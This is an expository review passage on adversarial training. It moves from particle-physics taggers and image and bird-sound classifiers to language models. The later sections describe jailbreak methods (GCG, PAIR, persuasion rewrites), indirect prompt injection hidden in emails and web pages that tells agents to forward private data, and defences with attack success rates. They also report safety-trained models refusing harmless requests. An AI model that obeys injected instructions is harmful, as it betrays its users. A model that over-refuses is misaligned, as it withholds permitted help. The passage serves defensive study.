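De Moor calls these results preliminary. They come from one selection and from plots of a single jet per collision, without a summary number such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also compare how well simulation agrees with recorded data, not which version finds more bottom jets in recorded data at the same rate of mistakes.

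The evidence from scale factors is less encouraging. De Moor reports that RobustParT's scale factors for 2022 data were not significantly better than ParticleNet's, and suggests that its extra robustness may be too small compared with the actual mismodelling. This comparison also lacks a Particle Transformer trained only on nominal samples. If that model would have had worse scale factors than ParticleNet, adversarial training could have helped without making RobustParT better than ParticleNet.

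De Moor expected the calibration of UParT to settle the matter. Seidel (2026), in *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3*, reports that CMS has successfully commissioned UParT on recent collisions, but gives no scale factors for it. To settle the matter, physicists would need to calibrate both the adversarially trained and nominal versions on the same jets, then compare their efficiencies and uncertainties at equal misidentification rates.

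Researchers outside CMS can now run a similar test on a smaller scale. For *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques*, Stein converted public CMS data into formats that ordinary machine-learning tools can read. The result is the first open dataset for tagging this common type of jet that includes both simulated and recorded jets.

### Training on recorded data

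Adversarial training uses no information about how recorded and simulated jets differ. CMS did use such information to train DeepTau v2.5, which identifies tau leptons that decay into hadrons (particles made of quarks). These decays look much like narrow jets. *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (Hayrapetyan, 2025) describes how CMS trained the network on simulated events and on collisions recorded in 2018.

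The method is the domain-adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues, in which a second network is trained to distinguish recorded events from simulated ones. The recorded events need no tau labels, because the second network needs only a label for each event's dataset.

CMS also removed four inputs used in earlier versions. One was the tau candidate's angle around the beam, which made the network more dependent on detector conditions. The other three were the coordinates of a point on the main track, which the simulation reproduced poorly. Removing an input protects the network against any error in it, however large, but also discards any useful information it carried.

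Domain adaptation can respond to the actual mismodelling, including coordinated errors across many inputs that a gradient attack would miss. But if the recorded sample contains a larger share of real taus than the simulated one, the second network can use the signs of a tau to tell the datasets apart, which pushes the main network to suppress the features it needs. Adversarial training avoids this problem. CMS aimed the adaptation at the region with the purest sample of taus. The network may also adapt to conditions specific to 2018, so CMS tested it on 2022 collisions too.

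Mastrapasqua (2025), in *Advancements in Tau Reconstruction and Identification with the CMS experiment*, shows that the scale factors of DeepTau v2.5 for 2018 data are closer to 1 than those of v2.1. In simulation, v2.5 also misidentifies 30–50% fewer jets as taus at a given tau efficiency. These gains cannot all be attributed to domain adaptation, because v2.5 also had a larger and better-balanced training set.

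Mastrapasqua also compares DeepTau v2.5, ParticleNet and UParT on 2024 collision data, before full calibration. DeepTau agreed best with simulation, which Mastrapasqua attributes to domain adaptation. However, the three taggers start from differently reconstructed tau candidates and let through different backgrounds, and errors in simulating those backgrounds also affect the agreement. ParticleNet agreed less well with simulation than DeepTau but was the best of the three at rejecting jets produced alongside W bosons.

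## Accuracy and robustness on other datasets

Photographs are easier to work with than recorded jets because researchers can collect images from a new source, label them and test a trained network on them directly. They can measure robust accuracy on the new images to learn whether resistance to attacks carries over, and nominal accuracy to learn whether adversarial training also helps on unperturbed images.

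A model's accuracy and robustness on other datasets can be very different. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's separate ranking for corrupted images. On altered and newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, it classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but only 0.5% under attack. A ResNet-18 trained against PGD classified 64.6% correctly without an attack and 30.2% under attack.

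### Robustness and pixel values

Robust accuracy can change a lot even when the images still show the same things. Ding and colleagues altered the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images and trained new networks on each version. One alteration pushed every value towards 0 or 1. At their level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91, and people can still recognize the images.

With nominal training, accuracy hardly changed up to that level. With PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7%, while nominal accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pulling the pixel values towards the middle of the range lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%.

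They saw a similar contrast with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and a version that kept only the outlines.

| Images | Nominal training, nominal accuracy | PGD training, nominal accuracy | PGD training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines of clothes | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify when there is no attack, but they are much easier to defend. Each pixel is either black or white, so a small change in its value cannot turn one into the other.

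Ding and colleagues tested two more specific explanations. The first is that pixels close to 0 or 1 leave the attack less room, because pixel values cannot go beyond those limits. When they let the attack exceed the limits, the results did not change as this explanation predicts. The second is that pushing pixels to the extremes makes images harder to attack because it also moves the classes further apart. They shrank the range of black-and-white MNIST digits until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version. The black-and-white digits still resisted 98.6% of attacks, compared with 91.3% for the blurred ones, so distance alone does not explain the difference.

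Making CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker before training barely changed the accuracy of nominal networks, but the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks varied widely. The same training method could therefore give quite different robustness on pictures from two cameras if one produces brighter images. Each network was trained and tested on the same version of the dataset, so these experiments do not show how a trained network performs on images unlike its training data.

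### Attacks on images from other sources

Li and colleagues tested 706 finished networks, most trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each dataset, they used four sets of new images, including newly sampled test sets and artistic renditions. They also applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and contrast changes, to the original test images at five levels of severity each. They then attacked all these images with the same perturbation budget as in training, using an attack that is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

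| Training images and budget | Average fall in robust accuracy | Predicted ceiling on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 27 points | 43% |

On other data, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on Li and colleagues' list fell from 93.2% to 76.0% in nominal accuracy and from 70.7% to 44.4% in robust accuracy. The fast-trained network of Wong and Rice fell from 43.3% to 25.3% in robust accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the original test set brings diminishing returns elsewhere, because better networks lose more percentage points. However, the stronger network kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy here, 63% compared with 58%.

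For most kinds of shift, robust accuracy on the new images rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original ones. The predicted ceilings come from extending that line to 100% robust accuracy on the original test set. The stronger of the two networks above scores 27.4 points higher on the original images and 19.1 points higher on the shifted ones, or about 0.7 points for each original point. Extending the line through these two networks to 100% gives a rough ceiling of 65%, close to the 66% from the full set of networks. If robust accuracy on the original images levels off near 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues predict, the same line gives only about 58%.

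The forecast depends on future methods following the old trend, but some existing methods already exceed it. Extra training data raised robust accuracy on shifted images by more than the trend predicts, and generated images worked about as well as real ones. Larger networks also exceeded the trend, and vision transformers did so by the widest margin of any design tested.

### Fog, contrast and noise

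Robust accuracy falls much more under some corruptions than others. For CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, it fell by 32 points on images with altered contrast and by 30 points on foggy images, but by only 8 to 12 points on average under three types of noise. For ImageNet networks, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on clear images brought a gain of only about one point on foggy images.

One likely reason is that low contrast makes the attack stronger relative to the picture. Halving the contrast also halves the difference between an object and its surroundings, but the attacker can still shift each pixel by 8. For a network that compares neighbouring pixels, this is like a shift of 16 on the original image. When the attacker's limit doubled from 8 to 16, the accuracy under attack of the ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues tested fell from 49.1% to 12.0%. Fog also lowers contrast, by adding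 a pale haze to the whole image.

Noise is usually less harmful, but a few networks performed very badly under it. The HAT method lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Its rank fell from 22nd on the original images to 57th once Li and colleagues included shifted images and unfamiliar types of attack.

Without an attack, adversarial training seems to help CIFAR-10 networks most on noisy images. Accuracy on clean images barely predicted accuracy under Gaussian noise among nominal networks in an earlier study, but a linear fit explained about 80% of the variation among adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues attribute this stronger relationship to better accuracy on corrupted images, which leaves less room for networks to differ.

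Results on ImageNet are less favourable. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with nominal ones on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the corrupted images was a roughly constant share of accuracy on the originals, so the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on corrupted images roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on the originals.

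Rebuffi and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C. Adversarial-only training lowered its accuracy from 64.5% to 55.4%, while mixed training raised it to 69.5%. As a share of the model's accuracy on the original photographs, its ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 78% to 72% with adversarial-only training.

### Nominal accuracy on ImageNet variants

In 2019, Xie and colleagues introduced AdvProp, which trains a classifier on both nominal and perturbed images, with separate normalization layers for each, and uses only the nominal layers at test time. Classifiers trained this way were more accurate on unperturbed ImageNet photographs than those trained only on nominal images.

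Rebuffi and colleagues reproduced the effect with the two classification tokens described earlier, then tested how well it carried over to other images. They compared three networks of the same design. For the mixed network, they used a weighted average of the nominal and adversarial tokens.

| Test images | Nominal | Adversarial-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6% | 76.9% | 83.4% |
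| ImageNet with revised labels | 87.3% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-V2, a new test set made by the original procedure | 71.4% | 64.8% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs selected because they fool classifiers | 28.0% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 47.9% | 55.8% | 54.2% |
| Sketches | 34.4% | 40.1% | 40.4% |
| Shape of one class with the texture of another | 30.5% | 59.5% | 41.3% |
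| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 64.5% | 55.4% | 69.5% |
| Mean | 55.8% | 56.1% | 60.6% |

Mixed training raised the mean from 55.84% to 60.56% and beat nominal training in every row. The first two rows use the original photographs, so they are not tests on other data. Across the remaining six, the mean rose from 46.1% to 52.1%.

Adversarial-only training barely changed the overall mean because large gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy rose on paintings and sketches, nearly doubled on images whose shape and texture disagree, and fell on all the sets made from ordinary photographs. A small perturbation can alter fine texture more easily than a large outline, so the network probably learned to rely more on shape. Relying on shape helps when a drawing has the outline of a dog but not its fur, and lowers accuracy when texture is a reliable clue.

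The comparison slightly favours mixed training, because Rebuffi and colleagues balanced the tokens to get the best mean on these same test sets. The gain on ordinary ImageNet does not depend on that balance, since the nominal token alone reached 83.6%.

A network can do better on other images without separate weights. Herrmann and colleagues trained a fully shared network with perturbations at several scales, and it reached a mean of 58.9%. Averaging the predictions of two separate networks, one nominal and one adversarially trained, gave 59.0% but took twice the computation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining two ways of recognizing an object.

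### Bird recordings

The same approach has worked on sound. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird. They tested the networks on recordings from fixed microphones at seven field sites, where wind, insects and other birds often drown out a call.

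The networks take a spectrogram, which shows how loud each pitch is over time. Heinrich and colleagues trained them with a version of TRADES that uses a one-step attack. This version also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, which was meant to make robustness carry over better to unseen data. They used an eighth site to choose ε = 0.1, a tenth of the inputs' standard deviation.

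The measure was average precision, averaged over all species. It is high when the recordings that contain a species get the highest scores for it, and a perfect score is 1. Across the seven sites, training against attacks on the loss raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a standard network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned examples.

AudioProtoPNet's score rose by 0.07 at two sites and by 0.04 or 0.05 at three others. It did not change at the remaining two, one of which already had the highest score, 0.68. The noisiest site, where calls often overlap, had one of the largest gains, from 0.25 to 0.32.

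Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps more when the test recordings differ more from the training recordings. Across seven sites, the rank correlation between their estimate of this difference and the gain was 0.43 for the training method above and 0.75 for a variant that attacked the network's internal features. With so few sites, a correlation needs to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so both could be due to chance.

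These gains came with very little resistance to attacks. Under a ten-step attack at a tenth of the training budget, AudioProtoPNet's robustness score was 0.15 after adversarial training and 0.03 after nominal training, on a scale where 1 means no loss of performance. At half the training budget, the score after adversarial training was below 0.01. The theoretical guarantee for shifts within the budget therefore cannot explain the better results in the field. A regularizing effect is more likely, though the comparison does not separate the effect of perturbing the inputs from that of perturbing the weights.

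### Backgrounds and other misleading features

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the label and a feature that has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. For example, a network can learn to recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, then fail on a cow at the beach. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares general methods for coping with new data and finds that spurious correlations are much harder to handle than other shifts, even when several of those occur together.

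Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can make this problem worse, and they proved it for linear models. A simple case shows why. Suppose the correct output always equals one core feature, and a background feature happens to equal that core feature throughout the training data. A model with weights (1, 0), which uses only the core feature, and a model with weights (½, ½), which uses both, make perfect predictions on the training data.

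If the budget limits the total length of the shift, an attack can change the output by ε times the length of the weight vector. That is ε for the first set of weights and 0.71ε for the second, so adversarial training favors using the background. If the budget limits each input separately, the change is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is ε for both sets, so training favors neither.

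This can change when the features differ in scale. If the background feature is always three times as large as the core feature, weights of (0, ⅓) also predict perfectly, and an attack can change the prediction by at most ε/3. Adversarial training then leads the model to ignore the core feature completely, so it fails on new data with a different background.

Their image experiments partly support this. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one, and measured how much accuracy fell when the background did not match. Accuracy fell more than in nominal networks for nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's total length, but for only five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. For the ResNet-50 trained with a length limit of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the nominal ResNet-50.

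The result was similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of bird. All ten networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's length depended more on the background than the nominal networks did, compared with six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. The evidence is strong for length limits but not for per-pixel limits, since five or six out of ten is about what chance would produce.

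Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy there than expected from their lower ImageNet scores. But ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so backgrounds may not account for the whole loss.

A misleading feature can raise robust accuracy. Tinting CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green depending on the class made networks more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints. High robust accuracy on the original dataset may therefore depend partly on a feature that other datasets lack.

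### When perturbations reduce reliance on the background

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which the effect reverses. They studied data with one core feature and one misleading feature, and varied how clearly each separated the classes and how often the misleading one indicated the correct class. They measured accuracy on test data in which the misleading feature indicated the correct class only half the time.

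A rough calculation shows how the result can go either way. Suppose the core feature has an average value of 1 in favour of the correct class. The background feature has the same magnitude but favours the correct class in only 70% of samples, so its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An attack that can shift each feature by 0.1 lowers these averages to 0.9 and 0.3. The core feature loses 10% of its signal and the background feature loses 25%, so a model trained on the attacked samples relies less on the background.

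Now suppose the core feature has an average of only 0.5, while the background feature has a size of 3 and is right 95% of the time, giving an average of 2.7. The same attack lowers these averages to 0.4 and 2.6. The core average falls by 20% and the background average by only 4%, so the model relies on the background even more.

Wang and colleagues found that perturbations with a separate limit on each feature helped when the misleading correlation was moderate. When it was strong, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the misleading one. Perturbations with a limit on total length brought no consistent gain. Such an attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so it does the most damage to the features the model already uses.

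Most of the analysis uses adversarial samples generated once against a nominal model, but experiments that regenerated them at every training step gave matching results. All the data were synthetic, with only two features and a small perturbation budget of 0.01. In real images, it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes, so the theory cannot yet predict whether adversarial training will help or hurt a given network.

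### Robust networks and new tasks

Engineers often take a network trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a new task. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks, once fine-tuned, were more accurate on new tasks than nominally trained ones, despite being less accurate on the original task. Rebuffi and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on a mixture of nominal and perturbed samples beat networks pre-trained on either kind alone after nominal fine-tuning on small datasets.

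Fine-tuning can also change robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked a nominal vision transformer during fine-tuning on new image datasets. On Caltech-256, which contains images of everyday objects, nominal accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a weak PGD attack with ε = 1/255 peaked at about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10%.

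Accuracy on data from another source followed a different curve. When they trained on one style of image, such as photographs, and tested on others, such as sketches, accuracy on the new styles rose and levelled off along with accuracy on the training style. The starting network was nominally trained, so the experiment does not show how quickly an adversarially trained one would lose its robustness.

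### Why some networks gain and others lose

The effect of mixed training depends partly on the size of the budget. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks on seven smaller datasets with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured nominal accuracy on test data from the same source. On photographs of house numbers, mixed training raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.4% with the smallest budget but lowered it to 96.2% with the largest. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the largest budget worked best. Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on backgrounds grew almost steadily with the budget. The budget mattered less for bird sounds. At the site used for choosing ε, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.59 with budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

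The same network can gain on some test sets and lose on others, so the budget cannot be the whole explanation. The adversarial-only transformer gained 29 points on images with conflicting shape and texture but lost almost 16 on photographs selected to fool classifiers. Its budget, training data and training method were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the test images.

Accuracy on other data also depends on how nominal and perturbed samples are combined. With the same budget and training images, adversarial-only training lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs by 9 points, while mixed training raised it by 5. The mixed network could learn more about shape and still keep the texture clues that help with ordinary photographs. The bird networks and CMS's later jet taggers also kept a loss term for nominal samples.

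The amount of training data may matter too, but the evidence is weaker. Rebuffi and colleagues found that mixed training cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.4% to 2.9%, a much larger relative improvement than on ImageNet, which has far more images. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial samples help most when data are scarce. But the two datasets also differ in difficulty, and vision transformers tend to do poorly on small datasets, which leaves more room for improvement.

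If the type of shift matters most, it makes sense to train against changes that resemble the expected ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a generative model learns how a natural condition changes an image, and training then searches for the most harmful version of that change instead of shifting pixels individually. The learned changes worked on new datasets without retraining, and the classifiers also worked on stronger versions of the changes than they had trained on. The method requires knowing in advance what kind of change to expect and having examples of it.

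## Language models trained on ordinary and adversarial prompts

An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but has to change a language model's text input by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attack on an image classifier often succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while an attack on a chatbot usually has to produce a particular kind of output, such as harmful instructions that the model would normally refuse to give. Researchers call a prompt that does this a jailbreak.

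### Rewritten prompts and shifted word vectors

An attacker can perturb a prompt's text by having a second language model rephrase the request, or by searching for a string of tokens to add at the end. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, so any search covers only a tiny share of them. A common method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick promising token replacements and then tests them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that even a shortened version takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the network per adversarial sample.

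A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. Adversarial training can perturb these numbers instead of the text. The numbers can change gradually, so an attack much like PGD works on them. Ten steps take 20 runs of the model, about 128 times fewer than GCG.

The perturbation budget limits how far each token's vector can move. For Mistral-7B, it was 5% of the average vector length. If a token's vector is (3, 4) and its length of 5 is average, the attack can move it by 0.25, for example to (3.15, 4.2). Usually no token has the new vector, so nobody could type the perturbed prompt. A real rewrite of a prompt replaces whole tokens and often changes the prompt's length, which puts it outside the budget. The theoretical guarantee covers only shifts within the budget, so only tests can show whether this training helps against real text.

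### What the ordinary requests prevent

Xhonneux and colleagues trained with a loss that Mazeika and colleagues had introduced for R2D2, an earlier method based on GCG. Leaving out some cut-offs, it is

loss = −½ log P(refusal | attacked harmful request) + ½ log P(harmful answer | attacked harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | ordinary request)

The first term rewards refusing, and the second penalizes the harmful answer that the attack tries to produce. A model could do very well on both by refusing every request. The third term prevents this by rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests, which outnumbered harmful ones by seven to one in training.

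In mixed training on images, a nominal sample and its perturbed copy have the same label, whereas ordinary and adversarial prompts to a language model need opposite responses. The model has to learn to tell them apart, and it can easily rely on a superficial difference such as phrasing. The harmful requests in the R2D2 model's training data were mostly blunt commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests.

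The second term can also dominate training because it has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% makes little practical difference but lowers the logarithm by 4.6. When training lowered this term too far, models stopped answering ordinary requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off beyond which further reductions barely lower the loss.

This method is called CAT, for continuous adversarial training. A second method, CAPO, uses no ordinary requests and instead compares the model with its original version. It sets a target for how much the odds of a refusal over a harmful answer should rise. With the setting used for the Gemma model, the target is 7.4 times the original odds. The loss increases if the odds go past the target, so training doesn't keep making the model more likely to refuse.

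### Robustness to real text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests, using GCG and attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. One of these, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise the prompt after each refusal. They also asked 40 harmless questions phrased like the harmful ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates answers in conversation from 1 to 10.

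| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless questions answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 5.81 |

The benefit of training on shifted vectors clearly carried over to GCG, which neither method had used in training. The benefit against PAIR varied much more. With only 40 requests, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

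A control experiment links the gain to the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points with the attack. When they gave the vector attack an unlimited budget, it broke every model, which suggests that the models were not simply masking their gradients.

Adversarial training can make a language model refuse more harmless questions, and standard knowledge tests can miss this because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, its CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

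### Shifts around rewritten prompts

*MixAT* (2025) combines both kinds of perturbation. In about half of the training batches, a language model rewrites the harmful requests using various persuasion strategies, and the attack then shifts the word vectors of the rewritten requests. In the other batches, the attack shifts the word vectors of the original requests. The loss again includes ordinary requests.

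The main measure is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks works. XSTest measures refusals on 250 harmless requests that can look harmful. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 100.

| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | GCG succeeds | XSTest requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100% | 85% | 98.8% | 56.2% | 61.4 |
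| CAT | 67.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 53.7 |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% | 55% | 94.0% | 56.4% | 54.1 |
| MixAT | 15% | 12.5% | 74.0% | 55.8% | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 90% | 47.5% | 98.0% | 60.8% | 73.3 |
| CAT | 82.5% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% | 65.7 |
| Rewrites only | 70% | 52.5% | 84.4% | 60.2% | 58.6 |
| MixAT | 25% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 59.1% | 55.6 |

Training on rewrites alone gave little protection against GCG, and training on shifted vectors alone left models open to rewriting. Combining the two worked much better on both models, but it made Llama 3 much worse at handling ordinary prompts. The MixAT version refused 60% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 2% for the original, and lost almost 18 points on MT-Bench. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so a reader who saw only that score would think the training had done almost no harm.

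As with images, the model resists attacks better when training keeps generating new ones. When the researchers instead generated all the adversarial samples in advance from the original Llama 3, the share of requests for which at least one attack worked rose from 25% to 52.5%.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on who runs it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against their adversarially trained Zephyr. *MixAT* reports 42.5% for the released CAT version of Zephyr, which appears to be the same model.

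### Attackers that learn

Several studies from 2026 change the way adversarial samples are chosen for training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the perturbed samples that a model handles worst. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a penalty based on the word vectors and reports better robustness than earlier methods for the same usefulness.

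In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write the attacks. It starts without examples of jailbreaks and learns by trial and error. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and one for whether that answer fulfils the original request. An attack that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, so the attacker gains little by turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

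The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, then trains on the successful attacks in two stages. The first stage uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals, and it raised the model's refusal rate on these attacks from 0% to 48%. In the second stage, the model trains on its own best refusals, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on five kinds of attack it had not trained on. They scored each response from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a convincing and specific harmful answer). The mean score fell by 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When they trained on attacks from PAIR instead, it fell by only 29%, although the resulting model did better against PAIR itself. Training on a wider range of attacks therefore seems to help against unfamiliar ones.

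The gains were smaller against attacks that adapt. PAIR, which responds to each refusal, lost 20–28% of its score against the CHASE defender, while three other attacks lost 46–75%.

The training had mixed results on harmful requests translated into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. On one set of requests, the refusal rate rose from 54% to 69%. On another, the model became less safe, as the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77% and the harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, though that score is still low.

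The CHASE defender refused none of 100 held-out ordinary requests from Alpaca, the same collection that supplied its ordinary training requests. On XSTest, a different source, it answered only 44.4% of harmless requests and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Many jailbreaks use fictional framing, and the defender had apparently learned to treat fiction itself as a sign of a jailbreak. Its MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

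Models that score texts, including the reward models used to train chatbots, can also be robust to one kind of attack but not another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that training on shifted vectors or swapped tokens does not reliably protect these models against inserted content. For reward models, training on inserted content carried over better to attacks that shift vectors or swap tokens.

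### Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

Developers of widely used models have concentrated on a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent may come across while reading email or browsing the web. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to forward private messages, for example. The agent should ignore it and finish the user's task, since the user's own request is harmless and refusing it would also be a failure.

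*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. The developers simulated conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and collected injections that worked. They paired each injection with a response that completed the user's task, then fine-tuned the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning.

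The first test of Gemini 2.5 used 1,799 prompts with injections designed to fool Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. New attacks designed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. The adversarial training included the email tool in this table but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
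|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points. The unfamiliar tool does not fully explain the weaker results, since two of the three attacks lost more effectiveness on the calendar than on email. Natural-language attacks remained much more effective than random tokens on both tools.

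A plain warning against revealing private information, placed after the untrusted text, lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that case came from the warning. Shi and colleagues note that such a warning could also stop a model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections and rewards them for ignoring the injected instructions. In its browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each task, and 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Additional safeguards, including classifiers that scan web content, lowered this to 1.4%.

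Even when single attacks rarely succeed, a persistent attacker can still pose a high risk. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat, citing the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attack on the model never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

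Later models did better. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Its true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has made the search for prompt injections a continuing part of training. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that tries out injections on a simulated browser agent. OpenAI trained the real agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to all users of its Atlas browser. It gave no success rates and said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

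OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker, a model that learned by playing against a varied group of defender models. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting attacks and completing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in held-out environments. The success rate of one class of attack, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%.

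The 0.05% figure is for direct injections by the attacker that helped train the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

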